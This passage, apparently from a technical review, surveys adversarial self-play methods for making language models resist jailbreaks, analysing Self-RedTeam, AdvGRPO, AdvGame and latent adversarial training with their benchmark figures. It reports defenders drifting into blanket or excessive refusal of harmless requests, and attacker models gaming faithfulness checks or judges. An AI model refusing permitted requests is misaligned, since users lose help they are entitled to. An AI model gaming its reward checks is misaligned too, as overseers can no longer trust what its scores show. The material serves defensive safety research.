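The table would be the same if it listed chances of failure instead of success. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats tasks with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8 as medium difficulty, because at least 83.2% of groups in that range contain both successes and failures. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one small model, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing. With groups of 64, the figure was still 17%, partly because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never.

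The same arithmetic makes blanket refusal hard to escape. A defender that refuses everything beats every attack and fails every harmless request. Every attempt within a group gets the same result, so neither kind of practice changes the defender. The designer has to prevent that state or get the model out of it another way, such as by giving it examples of good answers to imitate. An attacker that never succeeds is stuck in the same way, which is one reason to train it separately before pairing it with a defender.

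Graded rewards soften the rule. If a judge scores replies from 0 to 1, eight failures can still get different scores, and the model can learn from the least bad one. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes small differences count as much as large ones. A group with scores of 0.50 and 0.52 produces the same weights as one with scores of 0 and 1 in the same pattern, so random variation in the judge's scores can drive the update. Grades can also teach something other than the intended skill. In one image-based system, a correct answer earns 0.8 and proper formatting adds 0.2. If all the answers in a group are correct, the model learns only about formatting.

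### Training on only the hardest attacks

Excessive difficulty had already caused trouble in image classification, where Mądry and colleagues' smallest network gave every picture the same label. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang et al., 2020) proposed "friendly" adversarial training, in which the attacker stops altering a picture once the classifier gets it wrong. As the classifier improves, the attacker needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks get stronger. Classifiers trained this way were more accurate on unaltered pictures than those given conventional adversarial training, and their accuracy on attacked pictures was competitive.

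Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built the system with the formatting bonus, test difficulty more directly in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*. The defender, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answers questions about pictures, and the attacker edits the pictures to mislead the defender. For example, if the question is where a phone is, the attacker might place a distracting object near it. An automatic check rejects edits that change the objects in the question too much, since those could change the correct answer.

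Before training, the program keeps an edited picture if the defender answers correctly in three to seven of ten tries. Bao and colleagues compared this balanced selection with several alternatives on two tests of visual perception.

| Training pictures | VStar, % correct | HRBench-4K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.01 | 64.12 |
| Unedited pictures | 74.79 | 71.75 |
| Hardest edited pictures only | 73.11 | 69.88 |
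| Easiest edited pictures only | 76.47 | 71.00 |
| All edited pictures | 76.47 | 70.75 |
| Balanced selection | 77.31 | 72.00 |

Training on only the hardest pictures lowered the VStar score by 4.2 points and the HRBench-4K score by 2.1 points, compared with training on the balanced selection. It also did worse on both tests than training on unattacked pictures. The other differences are too small to conclude much from. The VStar scores are consistent with a test of 238 questions, so 4.2 points would be ten questions, and the gap between the balanced selection and the easiest pictures would be two questions.

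The formula for $\sigma$ explains why very hard pictures would teach little, but not why they would be worse than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that rare successes are unreliable examples to learn from. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the model learns what success looks like from that attempt alone. On a multiple-choice question, that attempt may have been a lucky guess, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Wrong labels could also contribute. If an edit has changed the correct answer and the check missed it, a defender that sees the picture accurately will be marked wrong every time. The picture will then look extremely hard, so selecting the hardest pictures also selects mislabeled ones.

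### Rare attacks and attacks that always work

The middle-difficulty rule ranks challenges by how much the trainee can learn from them, without accounting for how much harm a failure would do. Suppose one attack on an email assistant works half the time and makes it send a silly reply, while another works once in a thousand attempts and makes it leak the user's passwords. The first attack's learnability score is about 250 times higher. But if leaking the passwords is 10,000 times as harmful as sending a silly reply, the second attack causes 20 times as much expected harm.

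Rutherford and colleagues offer some evidence for the rule. They tested each agent on 10,000 solvable levels, then retested it on those where it did worst. Agents trained on levels of middling difficulty did best there too. But they defined "worst" as the lowest success rate, which counts every failure equally, so the results provide little evidence about failures that are rare and very harmful.

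Giving the password attack more practice is necessary but inefficient. At a success rate of 99.9%, all eight outcomes in a group are the same more than 99% of the time, and the designer needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing a failure. When a failure does appear, the update is substantial. With seven successes and one failure, $\sigma$ is 0.33, two-thirds of its maximum, and the failure gets a weight of −2.65 against 0.38 for each success. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how this imbalance grows as the success rate approaches 100%. The main difficulty is finding failures, and an update based on only one will be noisy.

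The learnability rule also gives no weight to attacks that always work. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this ignores situations the trainee has never handled but could learn to handle. In security, those are the attacks a designer would most want to defend against. Regret does better here if a second defender can resist the attack, because the gap between the defenders is then large. The trainee still needs some way to begin succeeding, such as an easier version of the attack or the second defender's replies to imitate.

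Easier and harder versions can also help with rare failures. A kind of attack that works once in a thousand attempts may include a few wordings that work most of the time. If an attacker searches for those wordings and a program saves them for later practice, the defender can meet the failure often enough to learn from it. If the failures are scattered at random across all wordings, saving them will not help, and the designer would do better to limit the damage, for instance by not giving the assistant access to passwords.

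## One model as both attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

PAIRED needs three programs: a trainer, a trainee and a second agent. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model both to write jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, and to answer them. Using two models would take about twice the memory. Liu and colleagues also hope that a model attacking itself will find its own weak points instead of overfitting to an outsider's attacks.

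The attacker gains when the defender gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request, so the game penalizes both capitulation and blanket refusal.

### One round of the game

Each round starts with a seed, a plainly worded request from a pool of 26,000. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble the harmful ones. For example, a harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes public government files, while a harmless one might ask for a program that reads them.

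Half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones go straight to the defender. The model, acting as attacker, rewrites the rest. It disguises harmful seeds without removing the harm, and makes harmless seeds look suspicious without making them harmful. The attacker reasons before writing each request, but the defender sees only the request. The same model then answers as defender, under ordinary assistant instructions that don't mention that this is practice.

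A judge supplies three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The judge is usually WildGuard, a smaller language model trained for this kind of classification. The defender gains $h$ points for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for doing the reverse. The attacker's score is the opposite. If $h$ and $f$ are both 1, the outcomes are:

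| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Both roles also gain or lose points for following the required format.

### How harmless seeds punish blanket refusal

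With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point and one that always judges correctly averages 2. If every request were harmful, both would average 2, so training would not reward the defender for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The scoring also helps a model stop refusing every request, whereas the group scoring described earlier would leave it stuck. Self-RedTeam makes one attempt at each request and compares scores across the whole batch, so refusals of harmless requests score below average and training makes them less likely.

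The rewards still favour refusal in doubtful cases. Suppose the defender can tell only that a request has probability $q$ of being harmful, and that answering a harmful request would produce a harmful reply. Refusing earns $h + f(2q-1)$ on average and answering earns $(h+f)(1-2q)$, so refusing pays when

$$q > \frac{f}{h+2f}$$

With equal rewards, the defender should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds one third. Raising $h$ lowers that threshold. The designer therefore sets the defender's response bias by choosing these two numbers, regardless of how good the attacker is.

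*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also puts one model in both roles, but its judge scores replies from 1 to 5 for safety and gives the top score to a refusal or a safe redirection. A defender trained on that score alone could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Disguising the harmless requests also matters. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes training a guard, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. When the guard practiced on plain harmless requests instead of disguised ones, it refused more harmless requests as it caught more harmful ones. A model can easily recognize plain harmless requests, so it can answer all of them and still treat anything that looks suspicious as an attack.

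If the attacker could change whether a seed is harmful, it would shift the balance of harmful and harmless requests. It would do best to turn harmless seeds into harmful ones when the defender answers readily, which by the base-rate argument would teach the defender to refuse more. It would do better to make harmful seeds harmless when the defender refuses a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore reward the attacker when the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the seed, and penalize it otherwise.

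This faithfulness reward discourages cheating but doesn't prevent it. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%. The check also compares only the two labels, so an attacker can pass it by replacing one harmful request with a completely different one.

### The equilibrium theorem

Like PAIRED, Self-RedTeam has a guarantee that holds only at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues use a simplified score that gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, zero or more for a safe reply, and zero for a refusal. They prove that, at equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible request.

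The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender still gives some request an unsafe reply. An attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would always score −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average score is −1. But the defender could raise its score to zero by refusing everything, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof depends on refusal always being a safe fallback. Under the rewards that Liu and colleagues use, refusing a harmless request earns $h-f$, which is negative if $f$ is larger, and answering it harmfully earns $f-h$. The proof therefore carries over only if $h$ is larger than $f$. In an appendix, they treat the ban on refusing harmless requests as a rule of the game instead of part of the score, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. This isn't quite right, because the rule forbids the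 fallback that the proof uses. The proof would need another defender that is safe on every request and never refuses a harmless one, which is what the training is supposed to produce.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, which is that a defender that always refuses can be at equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which no reply scores above zero, the defender cannot do better than refuse, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender's score below zero. The theorem therefore guarantees safety but not usefulness. This objection applies more to the theorem than to the method, because in the real game harmless seeds reach the defender whatever the attacker does, and refusing them lowers its score.

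Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may also never reach an equilibrium. By the end of training, almost all of the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless. But the largest model they trained, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the disguised harmful requests in one outside test, so the attacker it trained against was evidently far from the strongest it could face.

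### Results on five models

That test uses the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the dataset whose plain requests supplied the seeds. A different system wrote the disguised requests using tactics from real conversations. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, which has no attacker.

Self-RedTeam also added auxiliary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own earlier answers to harmless prompts. Without this step, self-play cut the 14B model's win rate in a test of general chat quality from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding it brought the win rate to 38.1% but weakened the model's resistance to attack.

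The table shows results with auxiliary fine-tuning. Each cell gives the figures before training, after defender-only training and after self-play. The last two columns are calculated from the two rates, counting an answer as acceptance, so a higher $c$ means a stronger tendency to refuse.

| Model | Attack success rate | Benign compliance, disguised requests | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.866, 0.655, 0.539 | 0.992, 0.985, 0.966 | 1.30, 1.77, 1.73 | −1.76, −1.28, −0.96 |
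| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.864, 0.566, 0.489 | 0.992, 0.992, 0.979 | 1.31, 2.24, 2.06 | −1.75, −1.29, −1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.742, 0.505, 0.372 | 0.992, 0.988, 0.969 | 1.76, 2.24, 2.19 | −1.53, −1.13, −0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675, 0.259, 0.214 | 0.984, 0.941, 0.936 | 1.69, 2.21, 2.31 | −1.30, −0.46, −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 0.991, 0.432, 0.240 | 0.992, 0.894, 0.806 | 0.04, 1.42, 1.57 | −2.39, −0.54, −0.08 |

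Both kinds of training improved discernment in every model. Self-play reduced attack success more than defender-only training did, but most of that extra resistance seems to come from a shift in bias. Compared with defender-only training, self-play produced a slightly lower $d'$ in the three Qwen models and a slightly higher $d'$ in the two Llama models, but a higher $c$ in all five.

The shift helped here because the models had been answering far too readily. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the 14B model would handle 80% correctly after self-play and 74% after defender-only training. But a designer might get some of the same benefit more easily by raising $h$.

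These values of $d'$ are rough, because small changes near 100% compliance move them a lot. For the 14B model, the drop in compliance from 98.8% to 96.9% alone lowers $d'$ by 0.39. Without auxiliary fine-tuning, self-play had the higher $d'$ in all five models, by 0.06 to 0.26. Self-play may therefore have improved discernment, but by much less than the attack success rates suggest.

Self-play's advantage over defender-only training also varied between tests. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that circulated among users, the 14B model's attack success rate was 0.217 before training, 0.104 after defender-only training and 0.106 after self-play. The two methods performed about equally well on DAN for the other Qwen models and the standard Llama model too.

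Another weakness of the comparison is that the defender-only models appear to have trained on the plain seeds, while the self-play models also trained on disguised versions. Any source of disguised requests might therefore have helped, even a frozen attacker. Wallace and colleagues' experiments with frozen attackers are better evidence that an adapting attacker helps.

Liu and colleagues also tested the Qwen models against three automated attacks that adapt to the target. For the 14B model, self-play cut the success rate of PAIR, which keeps revising a single request, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell from 76% to 66%, a difference of five of the 50 harmful goals tested. The defender had practised only on single requests, and its resistance did not transfer well to longer conversations.

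La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam again and found smaller gains. On WildJailbreak, the 14B model's attack success rate fell from 0.845 to 0.661, and the 7B model's from 0.897 to 0.726. The starting rates differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the two teams' tests were not identical. The teams also got different results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that compliance rose slightly in all three Qwen models, whereas La Malfa and colleagues found that it fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Those falls amount to four to seven requests, so neither result is much evidence about over-refusal.

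Harmless seeds do not always prevent over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and used no auxiliary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests. With reasoning it answered 85.2%, but its attack success rate was also higher, at 14.0% instead of 2.4%. These rates give almost the same $d'$ with and without reasoning, so reasoning made this model refuse less without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning hardly changed compliance.

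### Varied attacks from a shared model

A fixed defender gives an attacker little reason to vary its approach, because a tactic that works once keeps working. In self-play, the defender learns to resist that tactic, so the attacker has to find another.

Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of attacker into 35 known tactics. When they trained only the attacker, one tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. They also calculated the entropy $H$ of each distribution, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly across tactics, and converted it to an effective number of tactics, $2^H$. This was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play.

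The difference is large, and it persisted among harmless seeds alone. It does not establish that variety made the defender stronger, because no experiment changed only the variety of attacks.

Sharing one set of weights may also hold the attacker back. La Malfa and colleagues argue that every update to the defender also changes the attacker, and that the two roles' updates conflict. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this conflict in a larger Qwen model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposed. The average was −0.0083 when both roles used the same weights. With separate adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model), it was indistinguishable from zero. The conflict is real but tiny in any one round, and its effect over a whole training run is uncertain.

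A clearer sign of interference is that some attackers refused to attack. In samples from the second half of training, Llama-3.1-8B declined to rewrite the seed 25.3% of the time, while the Qwen models almost never did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse. But the Llama model that had its refusals removed beforehand also declined 7.2% of the time. Before training, that model gave safe replies to only 1.4% of the harmful requests in one test, so it probably learned to refuse from its training as defender.

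La Malfa and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate adapters and got stronger attackers. Against the untrained 3B model, these attackers succeeded on 35% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Against the untrained 7B model, the rates were 24% and 9%. Their attacks were also more varied in phrasing. But stronger attackers did not consistently produce stronger defenders. On WildJailbreak, separate adapters gave a much lower attack success rate than Self-RedTeam at 3B (0.721 against 0.885), but slightly higher rates at 7B and 14B. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use separate adapters, and fill half of each defender batch with harmless prompts.

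### Over-refusal after latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training shows how badly compliance can suffer when a model becomes very hard to attack. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker alters the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading a harmful request, to push it towards a harmful reply without writing any text. The size of the alteration is limited, as in Mądry and colleagues' work on images. Training teaches the model to refuse despite the alteration.

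Latent adversarial training produced some of the lowest attack success rates in tests where Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method, Self-RedTeam. But it also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on XSTest from 0.924 to 0.004, so the model answered only one of the 250 harmless requests. Self-RedTeam left compliance at 0.948. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell less after latent adversarial training, from 0.948 to 0.552.

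Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no over-refusal. Their version of Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model, complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The Llama result is also odd because the same model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests. It may have learned to refuse short, direct requests containing alarming words, which are common in XSTest, while still answering longer ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary conversation as the harmless training material, so the model got little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look like them. The run may also have gone wrong more generally, since the model's win rate in the chat test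 fell from 24.7% to 9.7%. The figure of 0.004 is best read as a warning about how far over-refusal can go unnoticed, not as a typical result of latent adversarial training.

### Dependence on the judge

All three labels in Self-RedTeam come from the judge, so the defender learns the judge's definition of harm. It is especially damaging when the judge labels a disguised harmless request as harmful, because the defender then earns points for refusing it. The attacker loses its faithfulness reward in that case, which discourages disguises that cause this mistake. But as a result, the defender gets the most practice on requests the judge classifies correctly, and may learn little about the hardest ones.

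Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that the safety gains are not just a product of the judge's errors. First, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures. Second, they used other judges to score the automated attacks, GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark for the other two. Third, several benchmarks come with their own labels for which requests are harmful.

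The change of judge is the most convincing of these, although two judges can share blind spots. The benchmark labels help less because they show only whether a request is harmful, and something still has to determine whether the reply was a refusal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also gives good reason to doubt the HarmBench classifier. In that study, people labelled 6,642 replies to harmful requests, many of which had been disguised by automated attacks. One automatic judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 as harmful. Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, averaged only slightly better than chance at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones. Selecting only flagged replies makes the task unusually hard, so the judges would do better on a normal mix. Still, false alarms inflate reported attack success rates.

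Inflation alone would not create the improvement that Liu and colleagues report, since it affects the scores both before and after training. But training could change how the model writes, and so how often the judge is wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that changing style but not content can reverse a safety judge's verdict, and that the ranking of models on a standard set of jailbreaks depends on the judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) ran similar tests on four judges, including WildGuard.

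Human labels on a sample of replies from before and after training would address this directly. The sample should include replies to disguised harmless requests, because if the judge and the defender both mistake such a request for a harmful one, the judge could count an unnecessary refusal as correct.

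## A staged schedule for separate attacker and defender models

If the attacker and defender have separate weights, unlike in Self-RedTeam, the designer can choose which one trains first and for how long. In AdvGRPO, a method from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, the attacker trains alone before the defender starts training.

### The schedule

In the first stage, the attacker trains for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, which stays fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a fairly strong target because the resulting attacks worked better on other models. In the second stage, Qwen2.5-7B replaces GPT-4.1 as the defender. The attacker trains for ten steps with the defender fixed, then the defender trains for ten steps with the attacker fixed, and they alternate this way for up to 500 steps. Half the requests in each defender batch are harmful ones that the attacker has rewritten, and half are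 harmless.

GPT-4.1 also judges the replies. It gives each one marks from 0 to 10 for how closely it meets the request ($m$), how harmful it is ($u$) and how detailed it is ($v$). The defender's rewards are

$$R_{\text{harmful}} = 1 - \frac{m(u+v)}{200}, \qquad R_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{mv}{100}$$

A flat refusal earns about 1 on a harmful request and about 0 on a harmless one, so a defender that refuses everything gets about half the maximum. The first formula also penalizes careful partial help. A safe reply with marks of 6 for closeness, 0 for harm and 8 for detail would earn 0.76, less than a flat refusal.

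The attacker gets one score for the harm it draws out and another for the quality of its request, including whether it keeps to the original aim. If the program added these scores directly, the one that varied more would dominate the update, so the program standardizes each score within its group before combining them.

### Why the attacker practises first

When both models start from scratch, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than finding a good one. The defender's reward then hardly varies, so by the $p(1-p)$ argument it has little to learn from.

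A model needs training to attack well, even if it doesn't refuse to attack. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 23.3% of held-out harmful requests. A copy with its safety training removed did no better, at 22.5%. After the first stage of AdvGRPO, the rate was 79.1%.

To test the head start, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three defenders with it and three without. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 21.8% with the head start and 32.1% without. The standard deviations were 5.4 and 16.9 points, so the difference is about as large as its standard error, and chance could explain it. The defenders trained without the head start were also less resistant on the other three safety tests, but those results come from the same six defenders.

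The head start may matter more for reliability than for the average. The means and standard deviations imply that all three defenders trained with it ended below 30%, while at least one trained without it ended above 40%. But the comparison does not show that the order of training matters, because attackers with a head start were also trained more in total. Removing the separate standardization of scores did almost as much damage as removing the head start, raising the average to 30.4% with a similarly wide spread.

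Another way to protect a weak attacker is to slow the defender's training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, started with an untrained Qwen2.5-14B attacker and updated it twice for every defender update. The defender, Phi-4-mini, learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to about 40% during training, so this defender did not dominate. The models and training methods differ from those in AdvGRPO, but the result suggests that a head start is not always necessary.

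### What a larger attacker adds

Bullwinkel and colleagues also varied the size of the attacker. When it increased from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, the defender's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but compliance with WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

By the measures used for Self-RedTeam, $d'$ was 2.18 after training against the smaller attacker and 2.02 after training against the larger one, while $c$ rose from −0.62 to −0.21. The larger attacker therefore seems to have made the defender more inclined to refuse without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, the defender would handle 82% correctly after training against the smaller attacker and 84% against the larger one. Each result comes from a single training run, so even the difference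 in resistance is uncertain.

Compliance probably fell because AdvGRPO doesn't disguise its harmless requests, so the defender can learn to refuse anything that looks disguised, as the guard in *Peer Pressure* seems to have done. A stronger attacker makes that shortcut more valuable. Compliance on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound alarming but are plainly worded, fell only from 95.6% to 93.6%, which fits this explanation.

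The head start could have the same drawback, since it also makes the attacker stronger. The experiment with three defenders of each kind does not show whether it does, because it measured compliance on XSTest and on plain harmless requests but not on disguised harmless ones.

### AdvGame and learning from comparisons

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also trains separate attacker and defender models, but updates both at every step from the start. Its method, AdvGame, uses comparisons instead of scores. The attacker writes two versions of a harmful or harmless request, and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge picks the better reply to each version, then decides which version was the better attack.

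The models learn from these choices through preference optimization. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a model now gives to a text $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability it gave before training. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = \log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta(r_w-r_l)}\right), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference. The attacker can still learn from two failed attacks, because the judge prefers one of them. That may be one reason AdvGame works without a head start.

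AdvGame also changes the attacker's objective. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker that gains whatever the defender loses, as in Self-RedTeam, could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender comply with a harmful request or avoid answering a harmless one. For harmful requests, the judge's instructions assign 3 to 5 points out of 10 to a flat refusal and 8 to 10 to a reply that redirects the user to safe information. AdvGRPO's formula instead gives the flat refusal a higher reward than the redirection.

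Training the attacker helped, though other parts of the design mattered more. With the full method, 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender succeeded. The rate was 16.6% when the attacker learned only to follow the required format, and 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. The full method also generates its training texts with a running average of each model's recent versions, which makes training more stable. Using the latest version instead raised the rate to 49.5%.

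Scoring replies one at a time also made the training curves look better, but the defender did worse on outside tests, so a designer who watched only the rewards would have chosen the worse method.

### Comparing the three methods

All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B but tested it in different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper. The table groups results by the team that measured them and includes each team's result for the untrained defender. All figures are percentages.

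| Tested by | Training | Attack success: WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Benign compliance: WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | None | 69.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| | AdvGame | 8.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | 85.9 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
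| | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7 | 25.7 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2 | 24.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | None | 86.4 | 39.0 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 22.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 97.9 | 96.0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO preserves XSTest compliance better than the other two methods, with 95.6% against 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame. However, Liu and colleagues measured 96.0% for their own Self-RedTeam model. Different training cannot explain the difference between the two Self-RedTeam scores, because Paulus and colleagues tested a copy that Liu's team had supplied.

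The likely reason is that Paulus and colleagues' test gives lower scores even to the untrained model, which scored 82.4% on it and about 95% on the other two. They had modified a standard set of safety tests, using GPT-4o as the judge and asking it about harmfulness instead of refusal. They do not report how much each change affected the scores. Compared with the untrained model on the same test, Self-RedTeam scored 0.4 points higher, AdvGame scored 1.2 lower, and AdvGRPO scored the same with the smaller attacker and 2.0 lower with the larger. On 250 requests, these are differences of at most five answers.

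The same correction makes the safety results easier to compare. On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate by 41% in one team's test and 43% in the other's, which suggests relative reductions are fairly consistent across tests. AdvGRPO cut it by 63% with the smaller attacker and 75% with the larger, and AdvGame cut it by 88%. However, AdvGame probably has some advantage over AdvGRPO on this test, because it took its practice requests from WildJailbreak's plain ones, as Self-RedTeam did. AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from another collection.

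The results on HarmBench and WildGuardTest are harder to compare. Paulus and colleagues counted only disguised requests in these columns, as did Liu and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues probably included plain requests as well, because their starting rates are lower.

AdvGame has the best overall results on Qwen2.5-7B but did less well on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 2.04 both before and after training, so the model became much harder to attack almost entirely by refusing more, even though AdvGame disguises its harmless requests.

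Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write the difficult harmless requests the defender needed. If they are right, disguising harmless requests helps only when the attacker does it well. They suggest adding varied harmless requests from other sources but did not test this.

### Attackers that settle on a few framings

AdvGRPO's main weakness is that its attackers become repetitive. Group scoring rewards attacks that reliably work but doesn't reward variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, by the end of training, the attacker used a few framings for almost every request and changed little except the wording.

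They tried two remedies that act on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Both aim to maintain the entropy of the attacker's token choices, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing token $i$ next. The first adds a bonus for entropy in the opening tokens of an attack whenever entropy gets too low. The second adjusts how much each token contributes to the update so that overall entropy stays steady.

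| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Steady entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average difference in meaning between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made attacks slightly more varied but less successful, and a somewhat larger bonus made them incoherent. Holding the entropy steady changed almost nothing. Neither method produced a real range of approaches, because a model can choose its words less predictably while repeating the same idea.

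Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these remedies only in the first stage, against a fixed GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had found that attackers become especially repetitive against a fixed defender, so this stage may itself make the attacks less varied.

But attackers can also lose variety without a head start. Tava measured variety by how much the attacks written for the same request differed in meaning. After 12 rounds of training against a changing defender, three separate attackers had lost 37–39% of their original variety. Their first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

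Some of the measured loss came from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to 28–32%. Tava also stopped training after seeing intermediate results that already pointed to narrowing, which may have exaggerated the final figures. The experiment did not include a comparison with a fixed defender, so it cannot show whether training the two models together helps or hurts variety.

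In two of the three runs, variety rose to peaks 41% and 66% above its starting level before falling well below it, so a designer who checked only the first few rounds would have seen no problem.

### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks

AdvGRPO's defenders improved much less on DAN's user-written jailbreaks than on the other tests. Even with the larger attacker, the attack success rate on DAN fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while on WildGuardTest it fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had overfitted to a narrow attacker. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the team did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

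AdvGame's results on DAN were also uneven. The attack success rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Good results against the training opponent or on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence of general resistance.

*Peer Pressure* reports that a single attacker and defender tend to settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much. The defender's reward can hide this because it keeps rising against an opponent that has stopped improving. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training once the attacker's success levels off, to limit overfitting. *Peer Pressure* instead measures progress against earlier opponents and an attacker that takes no part in training. It also trains several attackers and defenders, regularly replacing the weakest with copies of strong ones.

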